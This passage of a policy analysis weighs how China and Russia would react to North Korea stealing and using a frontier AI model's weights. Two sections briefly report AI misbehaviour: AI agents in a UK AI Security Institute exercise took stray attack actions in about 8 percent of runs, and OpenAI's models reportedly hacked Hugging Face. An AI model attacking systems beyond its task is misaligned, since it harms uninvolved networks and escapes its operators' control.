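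China is also building its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

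These rules would give Beijing a legal reason to stop a Chinese company from installing a restricted model in North Korea, but they would not keep North Koreans from downloading models that Chinese developers have already published. It is unclear whether the rules would apply to an American model that North Koreans had loaded onto a Chinese server and then sent home. Licensing would help a thief if it delayed the release of the best Chinese weights, because a stolen American model would stay ahead of the free ones for longer.

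American requests can influence China when they are part of a larger bargain. After the September summit, the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Fentanyl is an easier case than North Korea because the controls do China little harm and do not affect an ally. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi emphasised carrying out what they had already agreed (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). In this setting, China would probably be more receptive to a quiet American request about North Korea than to a public accusation.

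But Washington might not press very hard, because Trump wants talks with Kim. In August he cut short a large military exercise with South Korea and called the North "unthreatening and respectful", according to ISW (2026). After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, he said he would discuss the theft with North Korea if the accusation was true.

### Theft from Western companies

China has the most reason to tolerate hacking when the victims are in the West. The direct harm to China is small, and Beijing, which banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, has little sympathy for the exchanges. China also benefits a little, because North Korea can spend some of the stolen money on Chinese goods and needs less Chinese aid.

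China's response to the Binance theft fits this reasoning. On 2 November a South Korean reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the FBI's accusation against North Korea, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China was not aware of the situation, according to East Money's *Is North Korea Behind the Hack of the World's Largest Crypto Exchange?* (2026, in Chinese). The next day, Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) reported Kim Yo Jong's denial at length but none of the evidence. These public statements don't rule out a private complaint. Still, if China wouldn't criticise the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, it is unlikely to object publicly to a smaller one just because the hackers used a better model.

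North Koreans who work from China are also largely beyond the reach of American courts. According to ISW, one of them worked on software for the US Federal Aviation Administration through a Maryland man. The man received a 15-month prison sentence.

A stolen model would make China more likely to step in mainly if it ran in China. American investigators could then name a building and a company, and Beijing would find it harder to deny knowing about it. In 2016, after American prosecutors shared their evidence, Chinese police investigated Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company that helped North Korea evade sanctions, but many similar traders kept operating. China might likewise close the one server room that Washington had identified and leave the rest of the operation alone.

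### Attacks that reach Chinese networks

Attacks on Chinese networks would give Beijing the strongest reason to act, and AI agents make accidental ones more likely. In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, agents took stray actions of this kind in about 8 percent of runs. If North Korea ran 500 agent operations with the same failure rate, there would be about 40 stray attacks, and if a tenth of those hit China, there would be about four incidents. A few such incidents are plausible, although the exercise was not designed to predict them and careful operators would cause fewer.

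The historical evidence is mixed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack infected computers at nearly 30,000 Chinese institutions, by a Chinese security company's count. The United States later blamed North Korea, but China took no public action against the country. In 2023 China issued arrest warrants for the leaders of scam operations in northern Myanmar that had targeted Chinese citizens, and Myanmar handed over more than 30,000 suspects. In April 2025 China reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker for stealing Chinese military secrets, which also suggests that it would step in.

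These cases suggest that China acts when it knows who is responsible and can reach them. To act in 2017, it would have had to accept an American attribution that came seven months after the damage, and the attackers may not have been in China. A model running in Shenyang would be much easier to deal with, because officials could seize the machines and question the operators without publicly accusing North Korea.

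China would probably issue a warning first, then cut off hosting, and then make arrests if the attacks continued. It might skip the warning if the attacks damaged a hospital network or a power grid. North Korea surely knows this, so it would probably forbid its agents to touch Chinese networks, as many Russian criminal groups do with Russian networks.

### Selling the weights

China would gain from a sale to a Chinese buyer, which would reverse its usual incentive to stop a sale. Beijing would be more likely to make sure that the right Chinese organisation got the weights than to block the deal. It would most likely demand a copy, and might also order North Korea to sell to no one else.

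A break-even calculation shows what might hold China back:

*highest acceptable chance of exposure = value of the copy ÷ cost of being exposed*

If a copy is worth $100 million, and exposure would cost China $5 billion in lost trade and access to chips, the deal makes sense only if the chance of exposure is below 2 percent. Both figures are guesses. But the cost of exposure is highest when China is negotiating over chips and tariffs, as it was in late 2026, and the value of the copy falls as Chinese models improve. The deal makes more sense for an intelligence agency than for a company with foreign customers, because an agency can keep the chance of exposure lower.

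China would probably oppose a sale to a criminal group, which might use the model against Chinese targets or publish it. It would also object to a sale to a country with which it has territorial disputes, such as India, though such a sale is unlikely. Iran would be a harder case, because China buys Iranian oil but has told the United States that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. A sale to Russia would help a Chinese partner but also strengthen Russia's position in Pyongyang. China might respond by making North Korea a better offer instead of threatening it.

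China would have to act before North Korea delivered the file, whoever the buyer was. After delivery, China could punish the seller but not undo the sale. No public evidence shows how China would treat a sale of weights. Its proposed export controls suggest that it takes the spread of AI technology seriously, but they concern technology that China itself wants to control.

### Weapons work and the risk of war

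China would mostly tolerate North Korea using a stolen model to help with drones or missile software. It already tolerates the missiles, and it could not easily tell how much a model had contributed. On 2 November, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a North Korean missile test that the reporter said violated UN resolutions. She replied that China had noted the reports, and that North Korea had repeatedly stated its position on recent American, South Korean and Japanese military activity.

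Beijing objects to these weapons mainly because they give the United States a reason to strengthen its forces nearby, but this does not always make it angry with North Korea. When the United States installed a missile-defence system in South Korea in 2017 because of the North's missiles, China retaliated against South Korean businesses. Beijing also has somewhat less reason to object for now, because the American president is cutting military exercises.

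A serious risk of war would matter more to China. In 2017, as North Korea tested long-range missiles and Trump threatened to attack, China suspended coal imports from the North and voted for several rounds of UN sanctions. In May 2022, when war was less likely and relations with Washington were worse, China joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions. China seems to take its most severe steps only when it fears a war and wants something from the United States.

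A model that advised North Korea's nuclear commanders could create that kind of fear. According to ISW, a South Korean study found that the North was increasingly placing nuclear-capable missiles and rockets with artillery units near the front line. A border clash could then involve nuclear forces from the start, which would make a model's false warning of an attack much more dangerous.

China could cite a principle it has already accepted. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding does not bind North Korea, and a commander could follow it and still act on a model's bad advice. But it would let China discuss military AI with North Korea in general terms, without revealing what it knew about a particular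 model.

Biological weapons are the clearest case for a severe response. China's border with North Korea is about 1,400 km long, and an infectious disease could cross it whatever the intended target. Roytburg reports that at the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as a small agreement that every country could accept. China would probably be willing to use economic pressure to prevent such a weapon, but it would first have to find out about the work, and a small laboratory with one server would be very hard to detect.

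### A boast or a threat to publish

If North Korea claimed to have built a frontier model, China would hardly be troubled. Chinese engineers would doubt the claim, and officials could decline to comment. If tests showed that the model was American, foreign reporters would ask where it was running and whether China had a copy. China would then want first to show that it was not involved. It might privately tell North Korea to stop demonstrating the model, and it might remove any part of the model from Chinese servers. This is an inference from China's general dislike of embarrassment, since no similar case exists.

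If North Korea threatened to publish the weights, China would have reasons both to allow it and to prevent it. Publication would give Chinese companies an American model for free and hurt its developer. It would also give the model to every criminal and hostile government with enough computers, and Chinese police would have to deal with the results. China's choice would depend on how dangerous the model is and how far ahead of other models it is. China might welcome the release of a slightly better coding model, but would have good reason to prevent the release of one that could help a small group make a biological weapon.

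China's public support for open models would make it harder for Beijing to condemn the threat. It promotes them abroad as a way to share AI more widely, and their defenders can cite a recent case in which one was useful. According to Roytburg, the head of the AI company Hugging Face told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026, closed American models refused to help with its defence, so his team used an open Chinese one. Beijing would therefore probably object to the blackmail or the theft but avoid saying that publishing a powerful model was wrong in itself.

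The early days of a threat would be the best time for China to ask for a copy of the weights. It could promise North Korea some protection in return and tell Washington that it was working to prevent publication, and it might be sincere in both.

### Whether rival powers share an interest

The argument for expecting more from China starts from the premise that reckless owners of powerful AI endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that nations share an interest in keeping AI chips away from "rogue actors", which it defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that great powers can deter one another because each can sabotage the other's AI projects, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so the great powers should limit what those actors can do instead of relying on threats. The paper cites the control of nuclear, chemical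 and biological materials, where governments cooperated even though they distrusted each other, and calls for similar protection for the weights of dangerous models.

Later talks give this argument some support. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for the two countries' first AI dialogue. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as confirming a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

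The talks have not gone much further. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). On the morning of 24 September, before the summit talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) see a shared risk but expect competition to hinder cooperation. Two weeks before the summit, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Such statements give China an obvious reason to want the best US model.

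The main objection to the shared-interest argument is that China might prefer to get the weights quietly. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself lists stealing model weights among the hostile acts that rival powers might commit against each other's AI projects. If China would consider stealing the weights from an American company, it would hardly refuse a copy that North Korea had already stolen.

The comparison with nuclear material also fails once a theft has happened, because taking a copy of the weights, unlike confiscating enriched uranium, would not deprive North Korea of them. But China could still both acquire the model and restrain North Korea, by first taking a copy and then cutting off the hosting. Washington might see only the second step and thank China for it.

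The shared interest is therefore strongest before North Korea steals the weights, when China can stop servers at the border and warn it not to try. After a theft, the shared interest narrows mainly to preventing biological weapons, mistakes in nuclear command, attacks that spread out of control and sales to criminals, and it barely extends to ordinary theft from Western companies.

If Chinese intelligence found the stolen weights, reporting them through the incident channel would alert the American developer and invite questions about how long they had been on Chinese servers. China would probably say nothing unless the model had already caused damage in China and the government needed American help to understand what the model could do next.

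## When Russia would step in

Russia has less reason than China to limit what North Korea does with stolen weights, and more to lose from a quarrel. It has never publicly faced such a case, so its response has to be inferred too. Under the rule used for China, a government acts if the expected harm and outside pressure outweigh the drawbacks of acting and the gain from tolerating the operation. Suppose Russian officials score a North Korean hacking operation at 1 point for harm, 1 for pressure and 2 for gain. They would not send even a private warning with drawbacks worth 1 point, because 1 + 1 is less than 1 + 2. With the scores assumed earlier, China would send that warning.

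The scores are invented but reflect real differences. Western governments have already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine, so they have little left to threaten it with. Russia is also using North Korean soldiers and shells in that war.

### What each side gets

About 10,000 North Korean troops were still in Russia in August 2026, according to ISW. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine expected another 30,000 to 50,000. Ukrainian intelligence said that North Korea had begun sending a missile unit, with 120 ballistic missiles and six launchers, to the Voronezh region near Ukraine. North Korea had never deployed such a unit to Russia. It has supplied shells since 2023, although Ukrainian intelligence said in October 2025 that shipments had fallen by more than half that year as stocks ran low. North Korean labourers also fill jobs in Russia, which is short of workers.

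Russia gives North Korea fuel, money, military equipment and diplomatic protection in return for troops and missiles. The South Korean lawmaker Yu Yong-weon, cited by ISW, says North Korea imports more than seven times the 500,000 barrels of refined oil that UN sanctions allow each year. That figure covers all suppliers, mainly Russia and China. Russia also calls North Korea's nuclear weapons a "settled issue". ISW thinks North Korea could ask for more, and that Russian expertise would be especially useful for reconnaissance satellites and large warships.

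A dispute in autumn 2026 may show how much military cooperation between Russia and North Korea would survive a quarrel over AI. On 26 November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, had suspended some of it the month before. A Russian deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, had reportedly said that Moscow would help ease tensions between the two Koreas. According to AsiaOne's *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia* (2026), the pause covered artillery shells, ballistic missiles and Russian military flights over North Korea. North Korea also put a Russian request for more troops on hold, but its units already in Russia stayed.

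Ukraine has an interest in reporting a split between its enemies, and Reuters could not verify the account. Official sources in both countries mention no disagreement (Meduza, *Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea has stopped sending troops and missiles*, 2026), and the Kremlin declined to comment on the reports (Bremer, *Russia says North Korea relations remain ‘neighborly’ after reports of dispute*, 2026). Vladimir Putin still received one of Kim Jong Un's closest aides in mid-November, and on 27 November the two governments agreed on more joint economic projects (The Korea Times, *N. Korea, Russia hold economic cooperation meeting, agree to boost joint projects*, 2026).

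If the Ukrainian account is right, North Korea held back shells over a diplomat's remark, and it would probably do the same if Russia arrested North Korean hackers. But the alliance would probably survive, since troops, trade and high-level visits all continued through the reported pause. A quarrel over AI would therefore likely leave Russia without North Korean ammunition for some weeks or months, which would matter a great deal during the war and much less after it.

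### AI cooperation so far

The partnership treaty that Putin and Kim signed in June 2024 commits their countries to cooperate in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider. In July 2025 the director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said it was sending students, interns and researchers to "countries including Russia", but called UN sanctions a significant obstacle (The Moscow Times, *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia*, 2025). In October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs agreed to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, 2026).

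These reports show contact between universities, which could train people to run a large model. None of them describes joint work on one.

Cooperation on drones may be further along. Ukraine's intelligence chief said in June 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea start producing long-range attack drones of the kind Russia uses in Ukraine. Russia also has useful experience with AI guidance that it could share. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military*, from March 2025, describes Russian attack drones that use AI to steer by what their cameras see, so jamming does not stop them. This kind of AI needs far less computing than a large language model, which is partly why Russia has concentrated on it.

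The most suggestive recent development is an agreement between Russia's main security service (the FSB) and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau to protect each other's secrets, reported in *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026). It covers Russia's highest level of secrecy, which Russia has rarely included in such agreements. The two governments would want such an agreement before sharing stolen weights, but they would also want one for missiles or submarines, so it is only weak evidence of plans for AI.

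### Russia's shortage of chips

Russia makes no advanced AI chips, and its supercomputers predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex and Sber, Russia's leading AI companies. The sites held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

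All three of Yandex's supercomputers went out of service. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) believe soot got into the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Cleaning could take months and replacing the chips could take years. The specialists were judging from outside, so the real damage could be smaller.

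Even undamaged, these machines could not have hosted the largest North Korean operation considered earlier, which would run thousands of agents and need 300 modern servers. The biggest machine, Chervonenkis, is the most powerful supercomputer that Russia has publicly disclosed. It has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in 199 servers, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes of memory per second, compared with 4.8 for an H200, so by that measure Chervonenkis is equal to about 83 modern servers.

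New hardware is also getting harder to find. Russian companies imported thousands of AI servers through unofficial channels in 2024 but only dozens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to figures from the company Kodik in CNews' *Russian Business Looks for New Supply Channels for GPU Servers* (2026, in Russian). Yet Russian customers' use of rented AI chips was about six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*.

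China has not filled the gap in Russia's chip supply. The head of Sber went there in May to discuss buying its most advanced chips, but the talks were inconclusive, a person familiar with them told Reuters. As of April, Epoch AI (2026) had found no evidence that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, was selling significant numbers of chips abroad.

These shortages give Russia a stronger reason than China to want stolen weights. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames the country's technological stagnation on the concentration of political power. Stolen weights would give Russia a model that it can't train itself. The objection is that free Chinese weights would also let Russia skip the training, so it would gain only the stolen model's lead over them, a matter of months.

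Russia would have to run the stolen model on computers it already had to benefit before the model lost its lead. A server ordered on the day of the theft would take six months to arrive, which is two months too late if the model stayed ahead for four. One server from the Russian supercomputer Chervonenkis has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, so an intelligence service could run the model on a few servers that still work.

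The same shortage makes Russia a poor host. It could lend North Korea a few servers, but every additional one would come from a Russian company or ministry that wanted it. Russian officials might therefore refuse a request for 300 servers even if they didn't object to the project.

A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is one possible destination, and the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding has ordered a cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's newest chips. A Russian tenant could in theory sublet part of such a cluster to North Korea. But Kazakhstan would probably end the arrangement quickly if Washington complained, because it has good relations with the West and American suppliers could stop selling to it.

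### Hacking abroad and at home

Russia would tolerate theft from Western companies even more readily than China would. North Korean hackers already rely on Russian internet addresses and servers. Stopping them would protect only Russia's opponents, since the victims are in countries that arm Ukraine. Some of the stolen money may also pay for Russian fuel.

Russia has acted against hackers when it wanted something from the United States. In January 2022 the FSB arrested alleged members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said it was responding to an American request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. The arrests show that Russia can find hackers on its territory when it chooses to.

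Attacks on Russian networks would cause more trouble, but perhaps less than expected. Reuters reported in 2023 that North Korean hackers had spent at least five months inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker, before its staff noticed them in May 2022. Russia took no public action, and it began receiving North Korean weapons in 2023. It evidently cared more about getting those weapons than about the break-in.

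An AI agent that shut down a Russian bank or railway would be harder to overlook than a spy who copied files. Even then, Russian investigators might blame Ukraine first, because Ukrainian hackers regularly attack such targets. If they did trace the attack to North Korea, they could complain formally through the law enforcement agreement that the two countries' chief prosecutors signed in October 2026, when they also promised to fight cybercrime together (Sokolin, *North Korean, Russian prosecutors sign deal on combating terrorism, smuggling*, 2026). Russia would probably first demand in private that North Korea keep its AI agents off Russian networks, and would cut off servers only after repeated damage.

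### Buying the weights

Russia would have little reason to interfere if North Korea offered to sell it the weights. It could pay in oil or weapons technology, as in the barter described earlier, but not in large numbers of chips, though it could easily deliver a few. The first road bridge between the two countries opened on 7 September 2026, according to Charter97's *Kim Jong Un Has Stopped Military Aid to Russia* (2026, in Russian), and one truck could carry four servers across it.

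Russia could do little about a sale to China. It needs Chinese trade more than it needs an exclusive copy of an American model, and China could get the weights in other ways. Russia might offer North Korea a better price, but it would be very unlikely to threaten either country.

A direct sale to Ukraine is very unlikely while North Korean soldiers are fighting against it. The weights could still reach Ukrainian hackers through a criminal buyer, and Russia would want to prevent that. But Ukraine can already use American models through their developers, so the stolen weights would help it mainly with tasks that those developers block.

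### Weapons work, a boast and a threat

Russia would welcome most of the weapons work North Korea could do with a stolen model, because Russia uses some of those weapons itself. Better guidance software for the KN-23, a North Korean ballistic missile that Russia fires at Ukraine, would help Russia directly. China gets no comparable benefit from North Korean missiles, which also draw American forces to the region.

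Russia would be more likely to step in if North Korea used a model in nuclear command. The 2024 treaty obliges Russia to help defend North Korea if another country attacks it. If a model's false warning led Kim to strike first and the United States retaliated, Russia could deny that the treaty applied, but it would lose credibility as an ally. Fighting for North Korea would mean confronting the United States while much of Russia's army was in Ukraine. Russian officials therefore have a selfish reason to advise Kim against relying on a model, and they might offer him better radar data to persuade him.

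A biological weapon would also worry Moscow. Russia's border with North Korea is only about 17 km long, but Vladivostok is nearby and thousands of North Korean workers live in Russia. Moscow would probably object strongly if it knew of the work, though an epidemic would threaten China's border cities more directly.

Russia would risk almost nothing by boasting publicly about a North Korean frontier model. Its state media could present the model as proof that sanctions had failed. If tests showed that the model was American, Russia could repeat Pyongyang's denial, because it would have no chip deal with Washington to protect.

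Russia might even encourage a threat to publish the weights, because publication would give it the model for free and damage an American company. But if Russia had already bought a copy, publication would destroy the advantage it had paid for. A sale could therefore lead Russia to oppose publication, at least for the few months the model stayed ahead.

### What would turn tolerance into restraint

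The end of the war in Ukraine would probably affect Russia's willingness to step in more than anything North Korea did with the model. Russia would need fewer North Korean shells, and good relations with richer countries would become more useful. AsiaOne reports that Rudenko said in October that South Korea wanted to normalise ties after the war, and that the two sides were discussing direct flights. South Korea is one of the main targets of North Korean hackers, so it could ask Russia to restrain them as part of normalising ties.

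Suppose that, in the earlier scoring, the pressure on Russia rose from 1 point to 3 after the war and its gain from tolerance fell from 2 to 1. A private warning would pass, because 1 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Expelling the hackers, with drawbacks worth 5 points, would still fail. 38 North leaves open whether the rapid progress in relations between Moscow and Pyongyang can last, but even if relations cooled, Russia might still be unwilling to punish North Korea.

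Russia has the means to act. It provides one of North Korea's two links to the global internet, issues the visas that let North Korean IT workers enter Russia, and can delay deliveries of fuel or military technology without announcing it. Delaying technology may be its best option, since North Korea has few other places to get help with satellites or submarines.

### Two patrons, each waiting for the other

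China and Russia might each prefer that the other act. Suppose stopping a North Korean operation is worth 4 points to each, and a country loses 3 points by acting. If only one acts, half of the operation moves to the other country, so each gets only 2 points of benefit. The country that waits also gains 1 point of influence in Pyongyang.

| | Russia acts | Russia waits |
|---|---|---|
| **China acts** | China 1, Russia 1 | China −1, Russia 3 |
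| **China waits** | China 3, Russia −1 | China 0, Russia 0 |

China and Russia face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scores higher by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and get nothing, although each would get 1 point if both acted.

The example treats the two countries as equals, which overstates Russia's capacity as a host. North Korea could move a few servers' worth of work from Shenyang to Khabarovsk in days, because the weights are quick to send, but Russia doesn't have enough spare machines to take on 300 servers' worth. If China shut down an operation of that size, it would gain all 4 points and lose 3, so it would do better to act alone than to wait. Russia could then benefit without acting.

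Moving an operation from Russia to China would be easier than moving one from China to Russia. China has enough computers to host even a large operation, so Russia could not stop one by acting alone. North Korea's main difficulty would be that China watches North Korean workers more closely than Russia does.

Severe dangers can also remove the dilemma. If the points lost by acting stay the same, a patron that values success at more than 8 points does better by acting, whatever the other does. A biological weapon might exceed that threshold for both countries, while theft from an American exchange would fall far below it for both.

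The treatment of North Korean labourers is the nearest precedent. UN sanctions required all countries to send them home by December 2019, but tens of thousands are still working in China and Russia. Each government may have feared that the other would gain influence if it complied alone, or both may have wanted the labour. According to ISW, the two governments issued a joint statement in May 2026 opposing sanctions and military pressure on North Korea. So far, they have coordinated more openly to protect North Korea than to restrain it.

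An agreement between Russia and China to act together would also be hard to check. Russian officials could not easily tell whether China had closed a server room or merely moved it, and China would have the same problem with Russia. If the model ran on a few servers in Pyongyang, neither country would have any hosting to cut off, so they would have to put pressure on North Korea through fuel, trade or internet access. Each could replace at least part of what the other withheld.
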